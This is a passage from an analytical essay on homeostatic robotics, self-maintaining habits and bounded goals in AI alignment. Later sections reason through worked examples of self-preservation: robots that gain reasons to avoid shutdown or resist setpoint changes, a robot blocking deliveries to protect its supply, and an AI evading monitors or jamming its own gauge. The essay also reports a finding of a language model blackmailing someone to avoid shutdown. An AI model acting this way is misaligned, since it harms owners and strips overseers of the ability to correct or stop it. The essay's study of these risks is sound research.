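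Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer raise a different objection, about change over a lifetime. The theory describes a system that keeps returning to the same set of states, and they argue that such a system soon forgets its history. Organisms go through transitions, such as metamorphosis, that change what is good for them. A caterpillar needs leaves, for example, but the butterfly it becomes needs nectar. *The Problem of Meaning* replies that an agent which balances exploration against reward can reorganise itself without settling into a fixed state, but acknowledges that nobody had yet built the formal models.

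The objection applies more strongly to ordinary homeostatic agents. If an engineer fits the foraging robot with motors that run best at 60 °C, the robot's setpoint stays at 40 °C until someone edits the file that stores it. An organism's needs are not stored separately from its organisation, so they change when its organisation changes.

### Hardware and software

Jaeger thinks that no algorithm can have goals of its own, even inside a robot. His better argument is that organisms and computers are built differently. Engineers keep software as independent of the hardware as possible, which makes ordinary programs immortal in Hinton's sense. A cell has no such division, because its genes specify the enzymes that copy and read those genes. The enzymes work only once they have folded into the right shape, and folding depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

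In the setpoint test, a robot's setpoint can survive the robot's ruin because engineers deliberately separated the number from the machine. A mammal's target depends on cells that its body has to keep alive, and some targets would kill those cells.

Jaeger claims more than this argument supports. He says that an algorithm either acts on behalf of a real agent or doesn't act at all. This is close to a definition, and a critic who starts from a different one has no reason to accept it. He also allows that programs can simulate self-production. Cellular automata have done so for decades, and other programs can rewrite their own rules. But he doubts that such a simulation could capture everything an organism can do, and he expects any artificial general intelligence to come from a biological laboratory.

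His objection to robots also applies only as long as the robot's algorithm follows the principles of digital computer architecture. It would not apply to a machine whose controller was part of the material the machine had to keep repairing, no matter who built it or why.

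## Whether a learned policy maintains itself

It would be very hard to build a robot whose controller is part of the material it has to keep repairing. Some enactive researchers think an artificial agent could have norms of its own without such a controller. They focus on the agent's behaviour instead of its body, particularly on habits, which last because the agent keeps repeating them. If a learned policy worked like a habit, it might maintain itself even in a robot with an ordinary chassis, motors and battery.

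### Habits that keep themselves going

Students who cut across a lawn between two buildings wear a path in the grass. Other students see the path and go the same way, which wears it down further. If people stop using it, the grass grows back. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) uses this example to illustrate a self-sustaining habit. Repeating such a pattern of behaviour maintains the structure that produces it, and without repetition the pattern decays. On the lawn, the structure is the strip of bare earth. In an animal, it includes connections between neurons and whatever the habit relies on in the animal's surroundings.

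Psychologists have long known that repetition strengthens behaviour. Edward Thorndike's law of exercise, from the early twentieth century, held that each time an animal responds to a situation, the connection between the situation and the response gets stronger, other things being equal. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, trace the idea from Aristotle to William James, who called animals "bundles of habit". They say behaviourists then reduced habit to a correlation between a stimulus and the probability of a response, and cognitive scientists mostly lost interest in it. They want to revive a richer notion, in which a habit resembles a living thing because it would decay if its own activity did not renew it.

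Di Paolo proposed in 2003 that a robot could have a way of life without a metabolism. *The Problem of Meaning* presents this as an alternative for engineers who can't build robots that physically produce themselves. Xabier Barandiaran developed the idea in a 2017 paper on sensorimotor autonomy, an agent's capacity to sustain and regulate the structures that generate its behaviour.

Habits can arguably have norms of their own. A habit persists only if the agent performs it often enough, so some events help it last and others threaten it. The habit's own organisation therefore sets a standard of success. This standard fits the definition of an intrinsic norm, which requires that something's persistence depend on meeting the standard but doesn't mention chemistry. For someone who always drinks coffee on waking, an empty tin is a problem, even though their body can do without coffee. An account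 based on habits can therefore cover the many human norms that have little to do with survival.

However, a habit's norm can conflict with the body's. Every cigarette strengthens the habit of smoking and damages the smoker's lungs. Even if a robot had a self-sustaining habit, we would need a further argument to show that the robot, and not just the habit, had something at stake.

### Recovering from inverted vision

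Di Paolo's interest in robots of this kind goes back to an experiment he published in 2000. In 1962 the psychologist James Taylor had described a man who gradually learned to act normally while wearing spectacles that swapped left and right. Di Paolo wanted to see whether a very simple simulated robot could do something similar.

Di Paolo's robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network, and its task was to approach a series of lights. Di Paolo borrowed a principle from Ashby, who thought that a system should rearrange itself when an essential variable leaves its limits. The essential variables were the firing rates of the robot's neurons. When a neuron's rate went above or below a middle range, plasticity changed the connections leading into it until the rate returned to that range.

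An evolutionary algorithm set the details of the network, including the rules for changing each connection. It favoured robots that both approached the lights and kept their neurons within range. None of the robots encountered inverted vision during evolution.

Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. At first the robots moved away from the lights, which gave their neurons unfamiliar input that pushed the firing rates out of range. The connections began to change. After a long time, many of the robots, but not all, were approaching lights again and their firing rates had settled.

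The robot's behaviour thus helps to preserve itself. Approaching lights keeps the firing rates in range, which keeps the connections fixed, and the fixed connections make the robot approach lights. But the behaviour isn't a self-sustaining habit, because the connections don't decay. They would last indefinitely if the robot sat idle with its neurons in range.

The main weakness of the experiment is that stable neurons and approaching lights go together only because the evolutionary algorithm selected for both. Another network might be just as stable while its robot sat in the dark, and plasticity would then preserve that behaviour. Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo returned to this problem in 2008 with a model designed to tie internal stability more closely to behaviour. The limits on the firing rates are also as arbitrary as any setpoint, since firing outside them does not harm a simulated neuron.

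*Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) builds on Di Paolo's model and considers an animal that has already adapted. It examines whether this kind of instability could be a general mechanism for switching between ways of behaving, such as one for wearing the spectacles and one for going without them.

### Networks that avoid stimulation

Neurons can also learn to regulate their input without limits on their firing rates. Masumori's *Homeostasis by Action, Prediction, Selection in Embodied Neural Networks* studies this in simulated networks and in living neurons grown on an electrode chip.

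The mechanism strengthens the connection from neuron A to neuron B when A fires just before B, and weakens it when B fires just before A. Suppose A receives a stimulus whenever a robot is near a wall, and B makes the robot turn. When A fires and then B fires, the connection gets stronger. If the turn takes the robot away from the wall, A stops firing, so nothing weakens the connection again. If the turn instead brings the robot up to a wall, A fires after B and the connection gets weaker. The network therefore comes to favour actions that end the stimulation, although nobody has given it a reward function.

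In one of Masumori's experiments, cultured neurons controlled a small wheeled robot. Such neurons are precarious because they die without nutrients, but the researchers feed them regardless of how the robot drives. The learning rule also doesn't favour one action over another that ends the stimulation equally well. It preserves relief from stimulation, so turning left persists only as long as it provides that relief.

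### Wearing a path through sensorimotor space

Egbert and Barandiaran wanted a controller that would preserve the behaviour itself. They describe what the robot is doing as a point in sensorimotor space, which has one dimension for each sensor and each motor. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, the space is a flat map, and the point traces a path across it as the sensor reading and motor speed change. The path changes the controller, much as repeated walking wears a track into a lawn. They call this controller an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, and it follows three rules.

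1. As the robot acts, the controller leaves markers, called nodes, along the path. Each node stores its position in sensorimotor space, how the sensors and motors were changing at that moment, and a weight that starts at 0. The controller adds a node only where there are few already. Faded nodes count for less, so new ones can take over a neglected region.
2. Ten time units after the controller creates a node, the node begins to influence the motors. The controller averages the influence of the nodes near the robot's present position in sensorimotor space. Each one pushes the motors to change as they changed before, and also pulls the robot back towards familiar territory. The pull acts only at right angles to the recorded direction of travel, so it corrects the robot's course without speeding it up or slowing it down. The original paper misprints this formula, and Egbert and Barandiaran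 (2015), in *Corrigendum*, give the correct one.
3. Every node's weight falls steadily and rises when the robot comes back to it.

The last rule is

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where w is the node's weight and d measures how close the robot is. At the node itself d is 1, so the weight rises by 9 per time unit. With each sensor and motor scaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight rises only while the robot is within about 0.05 of the node. To keep its weight, a node needs an average d of 0.1, which it would get if the robot spent a tenth of its time exactly there and the rest far away.

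A node's influence is 2/(1 + e^(−0.0025w)), which equals 1 for a new node and never exceeds 2. After 1,000 time units without a visit, it falls to about 0.15. Nothing in these rules refers to a reward, a setpoint or a drive.

Egbert and Barandiaran first put a robot on a line with a single light. A training program drove it back and forth on one side of the light for 20 time units, or about one and a half cycles. The new controller then took over the motor, and the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same speed and distance from the light. When the experimenters put it back at its starting point, it soon returned to the same movement.

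They then gave a two-wheeled robot two light sensors and trained it in one of three behaviours: driving straight to the light, wiggling towards it, or avoiding it. Training lasted 100 time units, and they moved the robot to a random place every 50. After training, the robot kept up whichever behaviour it had learned, including the wiggling, for longer than the nodes would have lasted without visits. Its movements must therefore have been renewing the nodes that produced them. Egbert and Barandiaran call this their first clear example of a self-maintaining pattern of behaviour.

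In another experiment, the robot had no training and its controller started with 5,000 nodes the experimenters had generated from random walks. The robot still fell into repetitive patterns that exploited regularities in how its movements changed what it sensed. But some behaviours can't become habits in this model. For instance, the robot can't learn to change the size of its movements every ten seconds, because the controller responds only to the present state of the sensors and motors and has no clock.

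*Using enactive robotics* describes a later version in which a node loses all influence once its weight reaches zero, and the robot moves at random where it has no active nodes. One simulated robot acquired several habits. It repeated one of them between about 750 and 1,200 time units and returned to it three times in the last 500. The researchers chose this run from ten because it showed a variety of habits, and in some others the robot quickly settled into a single pattern. The habits of robots with light sensors resembled one another more than they resembled those of robots that could only hear, so a robot's senses influenced which habits it formed.

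The model has the circular dependence that Di Paolo and Thompson look for. A node lasts only if the robot visits it, and the robot visits because the nodes steer it there. But the nodes decay only because a line of code subtracts from their weights, so by Di Paolo and Thompson's standard the robot's habits model precarious processes but are not precarious themselves.

### Four tests

Any policy lasts if nobody deletes it. To find out whether a policy maintains itself, it helps to ask four questions about the behaviour it produces:

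1. Does disuse weaken the pattern?
2. Does exercise restore it after a disturbance? The disturbance has to affect the structure that produces the behaviour. A frozen policy may steer a robot back onto its route after someone pushes it, but driving the route won't repair a corrupted number in the network.
3. Does its persistence depend on the variables it regulates?
4. Does the standard of success change when the pattern changes?

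| System | Disuse weakens it? | Exercise restores it? | Depends on what it regulates? | Standard changes with the pattern? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeostatic policy with fixed weights | No | No | No | No |
| Homeostatic policy that keeps learning | Only if other learning overwrites it | Sometimes, if it still lowers the drive | Partly, through the reward | No |
| The *Need is All You Need* network | No | Partly, with labels from outside | Partly, through its learning rate | No |
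| Egbert and Barandiaran's model | Yes | Yes, while enough nodes remain | No, because it has no bodily variable | Yes |
| Animal habit | Often, but slowly | Often | Yes, in the long run | Partly |

If the foraging robot is switched off for a month, its network stays the same, even if its policy was still learning before. If it spends the month learning to climb steps, it may forget how to dock, because the new training changes connections that both skills use. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An engineer could also make connections weaken with disuse, by shrinking each one by 1 per cent for every day the robot doesn't use it. After a hundred idle days, a connection would have about 37 per cent of its original strength. This rule takes one line of code, so weakening with disuse is poor evidence of self-maintenance unless the system also passes the other tests.

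While it is being learned, the policy depends partly on the battery charge it regulates. When the robot lets its battery run low, the drive rises, the reward is negative, and the algorithm changes the policy. These changes tend to eliminate bad foraging. But once the battery is flat, learning stops and the failed policy stays as it was.

In the *Need is All You Need* network, the learning rate depends on the digits the network classifies. This doesn't help the network keep what it has learned, since its connections would last even at a learning rate of zero. After the labels change, more training can restore its accuracy, but only because the experimenters supply the correct answers.

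Egbert and Barandiaran's robots do best on the question about standards. A drift towards the light disrupts a light-avoiding robot's habit and supports a light-seeking robot's habit, although both robots have the same rules. Nobody has to edit a target when one habit replaces another. An experimenter still chose the habit in the trained robots, but nobody chose it in the robots that started with random nodes.

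These robots, however, have no battery to regulate. If one had a battery, it could circle a light until the battery ran flat, and each lap would strengthen the circling. *Using enactive robotics* mentions 2014 work by Egbert and Lola Cañamero on how a habit and a simulated body can share essential variables, which is one way to address this gap.

Animal habits are a less clear case. People can usually ride a bicycle after years without practice, so disuse may weaken a skill very slowly. An animal's neurons need the food that its foraging habits bring in, but a single bad habit can take decades to do serious harm. Someone used to driving on the left will feel that driving on the right is wrong, but they need food and warmth whatever their habits.

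### Does reward preserve the behaviour?

The policy that keeps learning may do more to maintain itself than the table suggests. When the battery is low, the robot docks. Docking lowers the drive, which produces a reward, and the reward makes the robot more likely to dock next time. *Using enactive robotics* lists reward as one of the ways a pattern of behaviour can reinforce itself. In a physical robot, docking also powers the computer that does the learning.

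The loop could be preserving either docking at that pad or whatever behaviour lowers the drive. If a better way to lower the drive became available, the agent would keep docking at the pad in the first case and switch to the new behaviour in the second.

Suppose the robot always arrives at its usual pad with a charge deficit of 4, and the pad restores one unit before the robot leaves. The drive falls from 16 to 9, for a reward of 7. After each visit, the algorithm moves the value it has stored for the pad a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, so after many visits the value is close to 7. The owner then installs a faster pad, which restores two units in the same time. The drive falls from 16 to 4, for a reward of 12. The new pad starts with a value of 0, but the robot sometimes tries things at random, and after n visits the value is

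12 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 6.8 after eight visits and 7.4 after nine. From then on the robot prefers the new pad and goes to the old one only when it tries something at random. The process that strengthened the old routine also strengthened its replacement. It preserved the robot's tendency to lower its drive, and kept the old routine only while that was the best way to lower the drive.

A robot with Egbert and Barandiaran's controller would keep using the old pad. Each trip renews the path to it, and the controller has no measure by which the new pad is better. If somebody drove the robot to the new pad often enough, a new path would form and the old one would fade, even if the new pad were broken.

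Reward can also lock in a behaviour. If the learning robot never tried anything at random, it would never visit the new, faster pad. That pad's value would stay at 0, and the robot would keep using the old one for as long as it worked. The old routine protects itself here, because it determines what the robot learns about. Engineers regard this as a failure of exploration and add random actions to prevent it. Past reward does less to preserve any particular behaviour when the learning algorithm works better.

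Animals seem to learn in both ways. In a study reported in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then paired the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill, and later let them press the lever again without delivering any pellets. Rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less than rats that had not learned to dislike the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before. After enough practice, pressing no longer seemed to depend on whether the rat still wanted the pellets. Later attempts to create habits through extra practice have had mixed results, particularly in people.

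A defender of the learning policy could reply that something can replace its parts and remain the same thing, as a living cell does when it breaks down its enzymes and makes new ones. Perhaps the robot's larger activity of keeping the drive low maintains itself, and particular routines are parts that it replaces as needed.

I think this is the best argument that a learned policy maintains itself, but it fails because the learning rule and the drive function, which replace the robot's routines, don't wear out or depend on the robot's success. In a cell, by contrast, the machinery that makes new enzymes depends on enzymes that also need replacing. If the robot forages badly for a month, its learning rule and drive function are still exactly as the designer wrote them. The robot would also learn quite different routines if the designer wrote a different drive function, and the imposed-norm argument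 relies on that substitution.

### A policy that needs its own electricity

An engineer could make the policy depend on foraging much more directly by keeping the robot's policy, setpoints and learning rule only in the main memory of an ordinary computer. This memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to rewrite every bit many times a second. Without power, the contents soon disappear.

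If this robot fails to dock, it loses its policy. It would now also lose a ruinous setpoint, such as the 200 °C target, because pursuing that target would burn out its motors and keep it from reaching a pad. The robot therefore passes the test about dependence on regulated variables, and the decay of its memory is physical rather than programmed.

But docking preserves everything in the memory equally, and would preserve a holiday photograph stored next to the policy just as well. While the power is on, a skill the robot never uses lasts as long as one it uses every day, and using a skill does nothing to repair it. A bacterium, by contrast, breaks down some of its own components and makes others according to what it is doing.

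To get closer to a living habit, the engineer could combine this memory with Egbert and Barandiaran's rule, so that the robot spent electricity to renew only the connections it used. Foraging would then supply the charge that maintained the ability to forage, and unused skills would fade. This would still depend on nobody keeping a backup from which the lost skills could be restored.

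## Bounded goals, shared needs and self-protection

A robot that kept its policy only in powered memory would lose its skills whenever somebody switched it off, which seems undesirable in a machine that people may need to stop. Some researchers nevertheless expect homeostatic goals to make machines safer, because an agent can satisfy such goals instead of always seeking more.

### The bounded-goal argument

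Many arguments about dangerous AI start from an agent with an open-ended goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that keeps turning its surroundings into paperclips because one more is always an improvement. The foraging robot has such a goal if its designer gives it a point for each piece of litter it collects, since the thousandth piece earns as much as the first.

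In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals avoid this problem. Past the setpoint, more of a resource lowers the reward. Charging from 80 per cent to full raises the foraging robot's drive from 0 to 4, so the robot loses 4 points of reward. This is stricter than diminishing returns, under which each extra unit still adds reward, but less than the one before.

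Pihlakas also wants agents to have several needs and to be penalized for the squared deviation in each. Suppose the robot is 3 units short of charge, its motors are 3 units too hot, and it has time to correct 4 units in total. If it fixes the charge completely and cools the motors by 1 unit, the squared deviations add up to 4. If it corrects 2 units of each, they add up to 2. A penalty that added the deviations without squaring them would be 2 in both cases, so the robot would have no reason to divide its time evenly rather than neglect its motors.

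An agent like this should also rest once it has met its needs. Pihlakas gives the example of a machine that makes about 100 paperclips and then stops. More ambitiously, he expects such agents to accept shutdown and new instructions, because they would assume that their setpoints may change and would gain little from planning far ahead.

### Supplies and the off switch

However, the robot that is fully charged today will have to charge again tomorrow, so it has a reason to protect its supply. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. Pihlakas partly agrees, noting that a need can be bounded on any one day and still recur without end, and that instrumental goals such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks may have no upper limit.

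Suppose that on one day in ten a delivery van blocks the robot's only charging pad and leaves it with a charge deficit of 4 and therefore a drive of 16. This adds an average of 1.6 a day to its drive. If the robot could keep vans out by dragging a bin across the gate each morning, and the effort added only 1 to its drive, blocking the gate would lower its average drive. The setpoint would still be 80 per cent, because it limits how much charge the robot aims to hold and not what the robot will do to secure that charge.

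The bound helps in one respect, because keeping the vans out can never be worth more than 1.6 a day to this robot. But it doesn't limit the harm to the owner, who needs the deliveries and might lose far more.

As with death, whether the robot has a reason to avoid the off switch depends on how the designer scores the end of an episode. If the reward is the fall in drive and the robot receives nothing after shutdown, the trip to the near pad is worth 14.66 at 40 per cent charge, and the robot loses all of it if somebody switches it off first. At its setpoints, the robot has nothing left to gain, so it loses nothing when it is shut down. A robot with a low battery therefore has more reason to avoid the switch than a fully charged one. A penalty on the drive itself or a bonus for survival would change this preference.

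A temporary shutdown is different, because the battery may drain while the robot is off. Suppose the charge falls from 80 to 40 per cent overnight and the algorithm treats the night as a single step. The robot gets a reward of −16 and then the discounted value of recharging, for a total of about −2.8, compared with −0.53 if it had stayed on and kept topping up. A robot that keeps learning would learn to avoid whatever usually happens just before someone switches it off, such as its owner walking towards it. A frozen policy that was trained without an off switch has learned nothing about switches.

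Changing a setpoint raises a similar problem. Suppose the owner wants to lower the charge setpoint from 80 to 30 per cent. A robot that plans ahead and evaluates the result with its present drive function would predict a drive of 25 at 30 per cent charge, so it has a reason to prevent the change. A robot that maximizes only the reward it will receive might instead have a reason to bring about a change, since at 40 per cent charge it would gain 16 points at once if the owner moved the setpoint to 40. Pihlakas says that an agent should neither resist such changes nor induce them, and that the details still need work and testing. A designer would have to add the willingness to accept new targets, since it doesn't follow from having a bounded goal.

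### Tests of bounded goals

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, describes benchmarks on a grid with 25 squares for the agent to move in. In the simplest task, more food is always better, while in the homeostatic tasks the agent loses points for having too little or too much. He trained agents with three standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms for about a million steps and tested them on layouts they had not seen. For comparison, he ran an agent that moves at random, one that follows hand-written rules, and the language model GPT-4o mini.

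| Task | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one food square with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but did no better than chance at keeping food within range. When the layout stayed the same in training and testing, the best score on the single-need task rose only to −72.91. These results suggest that a bounded reward doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, though such agents may still be able to learn to stop. The simulated quadruped learned to balance two nutrients with PPO, one of the same algorithms, after about 150 million training steps. Pihlakas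 also saw agents that did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the rest. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task, so its scores are weak evidence. Tests of whether agents accept shutdown or new objectives are still only planned.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on text alone. At each step, the model reads its internal levels and latest rewards, then replies with the number of units to consume. The levels also drift at random. The model earns 1 point for each unit it consumes. When a level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points per step for every unit of deviation. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

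Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to regulate. With two levels, both models repeatedly drove one far past its target, often after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both levels for about 40 steps, then kept raising the second until it was 227 units too high. In another, it mostly increased its portions by five units at a time until it was consuming 325 units in a step. That portion added 325 points to its score, while the surplus of nearly 11,000 units subtracted about 110,000.

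Another task had no targets but gave diminishing returns on two resources, so the best strategy was to balance them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten of its units into the first resource from the eleventh step onwards and finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. Adding a hint about balance to the prompt improved the results but did not eliminate failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may increasingly continue the pattern of their own past answers, which stay in the prompt. This explanation fits well with portions that rise in steps of five. They also suggest that training may have biased the models towards maximising a single quantity. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

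Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta show selected runs in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* and give no overall scores, so it is hard to tell how common the failures are. They explain that averaging would hide when each failure began and which level it affected. A count of failed runs would have shown how common the failures were without hiding those details. They also report that the models usually don't recover, but the task makes recovery slow, because a model can't remove a surplus and random drift lowers it by only about one unit per step. Even so, a model that had noticed its mistake could have stopped eating.

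Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. Neither model was trained on homeostatic reward. They read their rewards as text, in a prompt that told them to optimise for the best rewards, and the points for consumption had no upper limit. The tests therefore measure whether a language model keeps to a bounded goal when it also has an unbounded one, which is a realistic situation for a machine with both bodily needs and a job.

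A designer could instead put the regulation outside the language model. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe couples a model to six thermostat-like subsystems and describes their state in its prompt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with or betray the other, these agents cooperated more with some opponents than with others. This is some evidence that the design is workable, but not that such an agent would let people stop it.

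### Feeding a partner

An agent that regulates only its own needs can behave moderately and still let others starve. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man asked what would make such an agent share. Their simplest task is based on experiments in which one capuchin monkey could pass food through a mesh to another. At each step, one agent, the possessor, either eats the food or passes it to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step. An episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

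Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. In two of them, they added the partner's drive to the possessor's own with a weight of 0.5:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy? | Partner's drive added? | Passes food? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No | Rarely |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Often, whether or not the partner needs it |
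| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | More selectively, when the partner is low |

This result is unsurprising given the drive values, which are about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. A well-fed possessor that passes food to a hungry partner runs a 10 per cent risk of becoming hungry itself, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. Without the added term, nothing offsets that increase, even if the possessor can clearly see that its partner is hungry. With the term, feeding the partner lowers the possessor's drive by about 1.47.

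The partner's death also ends the possessor's episode, but this gives a well-fed possessor no selfish reason to share. Its reward is the fall in drive, so it loses nothing when the episode stops. A bonus for each step of survival would have given even an uncaring possessor a reason to keep its partner alive. The finding that observation isn't enough therefore depends partly on how death affects the reward.

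In the second task, the possessor moves along a row of five squares, with food at one end and the partner at the other. In the third, both agents move around a field, and at every step each has a small chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other brings food. In both tasks, episodes again stayed short when the agents had no added term and lengthened when they had one.

Real animals can't read one another's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The possessor learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression. In the row of squares, episodes in the cognitive condition averaged about 300 to 370 steps, close to the 333 steps an unfed partner would last from its setpoint. With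 the added term and a trained decoder, they averaged about 2,100 to 2,800. Even an untrained decoder gave averages above 1,100, which the researchers didn't expect and could not fully explain.

In all three tasks, sharing depended on the added term, which the designers wrote. With a weight of −0.5, that term would have rewarded the possessor for its partner's hunger. Vulnerability to hunger made no visible difference to sharing. In the first two tasks, hunger doesn't impair the possessor, but the possessor still shared when it had the added term. In the field, hunger can immobilise an agent, but agents without the term didn't learn to help.

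A weight of 0.5 also leaves the agent favoring its own needs. Suppose two foraging robots are each 4 units short of charge and one of them controls a single spare unit. Keeping the unit lowers that robot's drive by 7, while giving it away lowers the added term by only 3.5. The robot would do better to give the unit away only if its partner were 8 units short, which would mean the partner's battery was already flat.

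### Vulnerability as a basis for empathy

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue more broadly that a machine must itself be vulnerable to harm if it is to care about harm to others. They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and displaying suitable responses, which human sociopaths can also do. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

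The comparison with sociopaths is weaker than it looks because a sociopath who harms people usually wants something for himself, such as money or status, and a machine with no needs has no such motive. Giving the machine needs creates a possible conflict with people, and the proposal then relies on empathy to contain it.

Crable describes a version in which programmers give an AI internal variables that represent its health, so that undesirable actions upset the variables and good actions stabilise them. Somebody still has to decide which actions are undesirable. If the robot loses "health" whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, it is in the same position as a robot that loses points, and it may learn to avoid the monitor. Crable raises the same worry about threatening an AI with shutdown.

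Tying the robot's drive to people's actual condition would make a list of bad actions unnecessary, but the robot would have to estimate that condition. The agents in the food-sharing tasks could learn to read each other because they had identical expression networks, but a robot could learn little about human expressions from its own body. A robot that judged people's welfare by their expressions could also lower its drive by getting them to smile, much as it could by jamming its own battery gauge.

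There is also some evidence that states resembling distress make an AI system more dangerous. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2026 that internal activity corresponding to desperation helps cause a language model to blackmail someone who threatens to shut it down. Pihlakas and colleagues cite this finding in connection with their own results. The language model has no bodily needs, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that a machine with more to fear would be easier to control.

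### Whether an unmet need could harm the machine

If vulnerability gave a machine real feelings, people would have to consider its welfare as well as their own safety. The foraging robot's drive rises when its battery runs low, but philosophers disagree about what it would take for this to be bad for the robot.

Peter Singer holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On this view the robot's needs count only if it feels something, and a high drive doesn't prove that it does. Nor is a negative reward by itself a pain, since adding 100 to every reward could make all of an agent's penalties positive, and an agent that can't die would still learn the same policy. Scientists disagree about what would be better evidence. Damasio and the neuroscientist Anil Seth closely link feeling to the regulation of a living body, so they have some reason to look at homeostatic machines.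 Global workspace theory explains consciousness by the way information becomes available throughout a system, so its supporters would look at how the robot's software shares information and give its battery no special weight.

According to another family of theories, things go well for someone who gets what they want. Whether these theories cover the robot depends on what wanting is. Timothy Schroeder proposed in 2004, roughly, that to want something is to represent it in a way that drives reward-based learning. A robot that was still learning from its drive might want things in this sense, but so might one that learned from a reward for litter. A robot with a frozen policy probably wouldn't, even if its battery were about to run out.

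Some environmental philosophers think that a thing can have interests without experiencing anything. Paul Taylor argued in 1986 that every living organism has a good of its own, because its activity serves its own continued existence. He argued that machines don't, because their purposes come from the people who make them. Like the enactive critics' argument, his position therefore depends on where norms come from, which is disputed. It would be hardest to defend in the case of a machine that had to rebuild itself.

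Because of this uncertainty, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a worldwide moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody knows what produces suffering, and that anyone who created it in software could copy it in enormous numbers. This worry applies to homeostatic training because agents commonly learn by failing. If the simulated quadruped felt anything when it ran short of a nutrient, its training would have involved a lot of hunger.

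A moratorium could also stop useful work on systems that very few people believe can feel, such as a quadruped whose hunger consists of two numbers, and regulators would have to apply it while researchers still disagree about consciousness. Engineers can also get much of what they want from homeostatic design without trying to create feeling. For example, temperature sensors can detect overheating before a robot's motors burn out, and a weighted term can make the robot share its charge.

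Christov-Moore and colleagues can't take that option if they are right that empathy requires a machine to feel harm. If they succeeded, they would create a machine that could suffer, and engineers could no longer train it by repeatedly letting its battery run flat.
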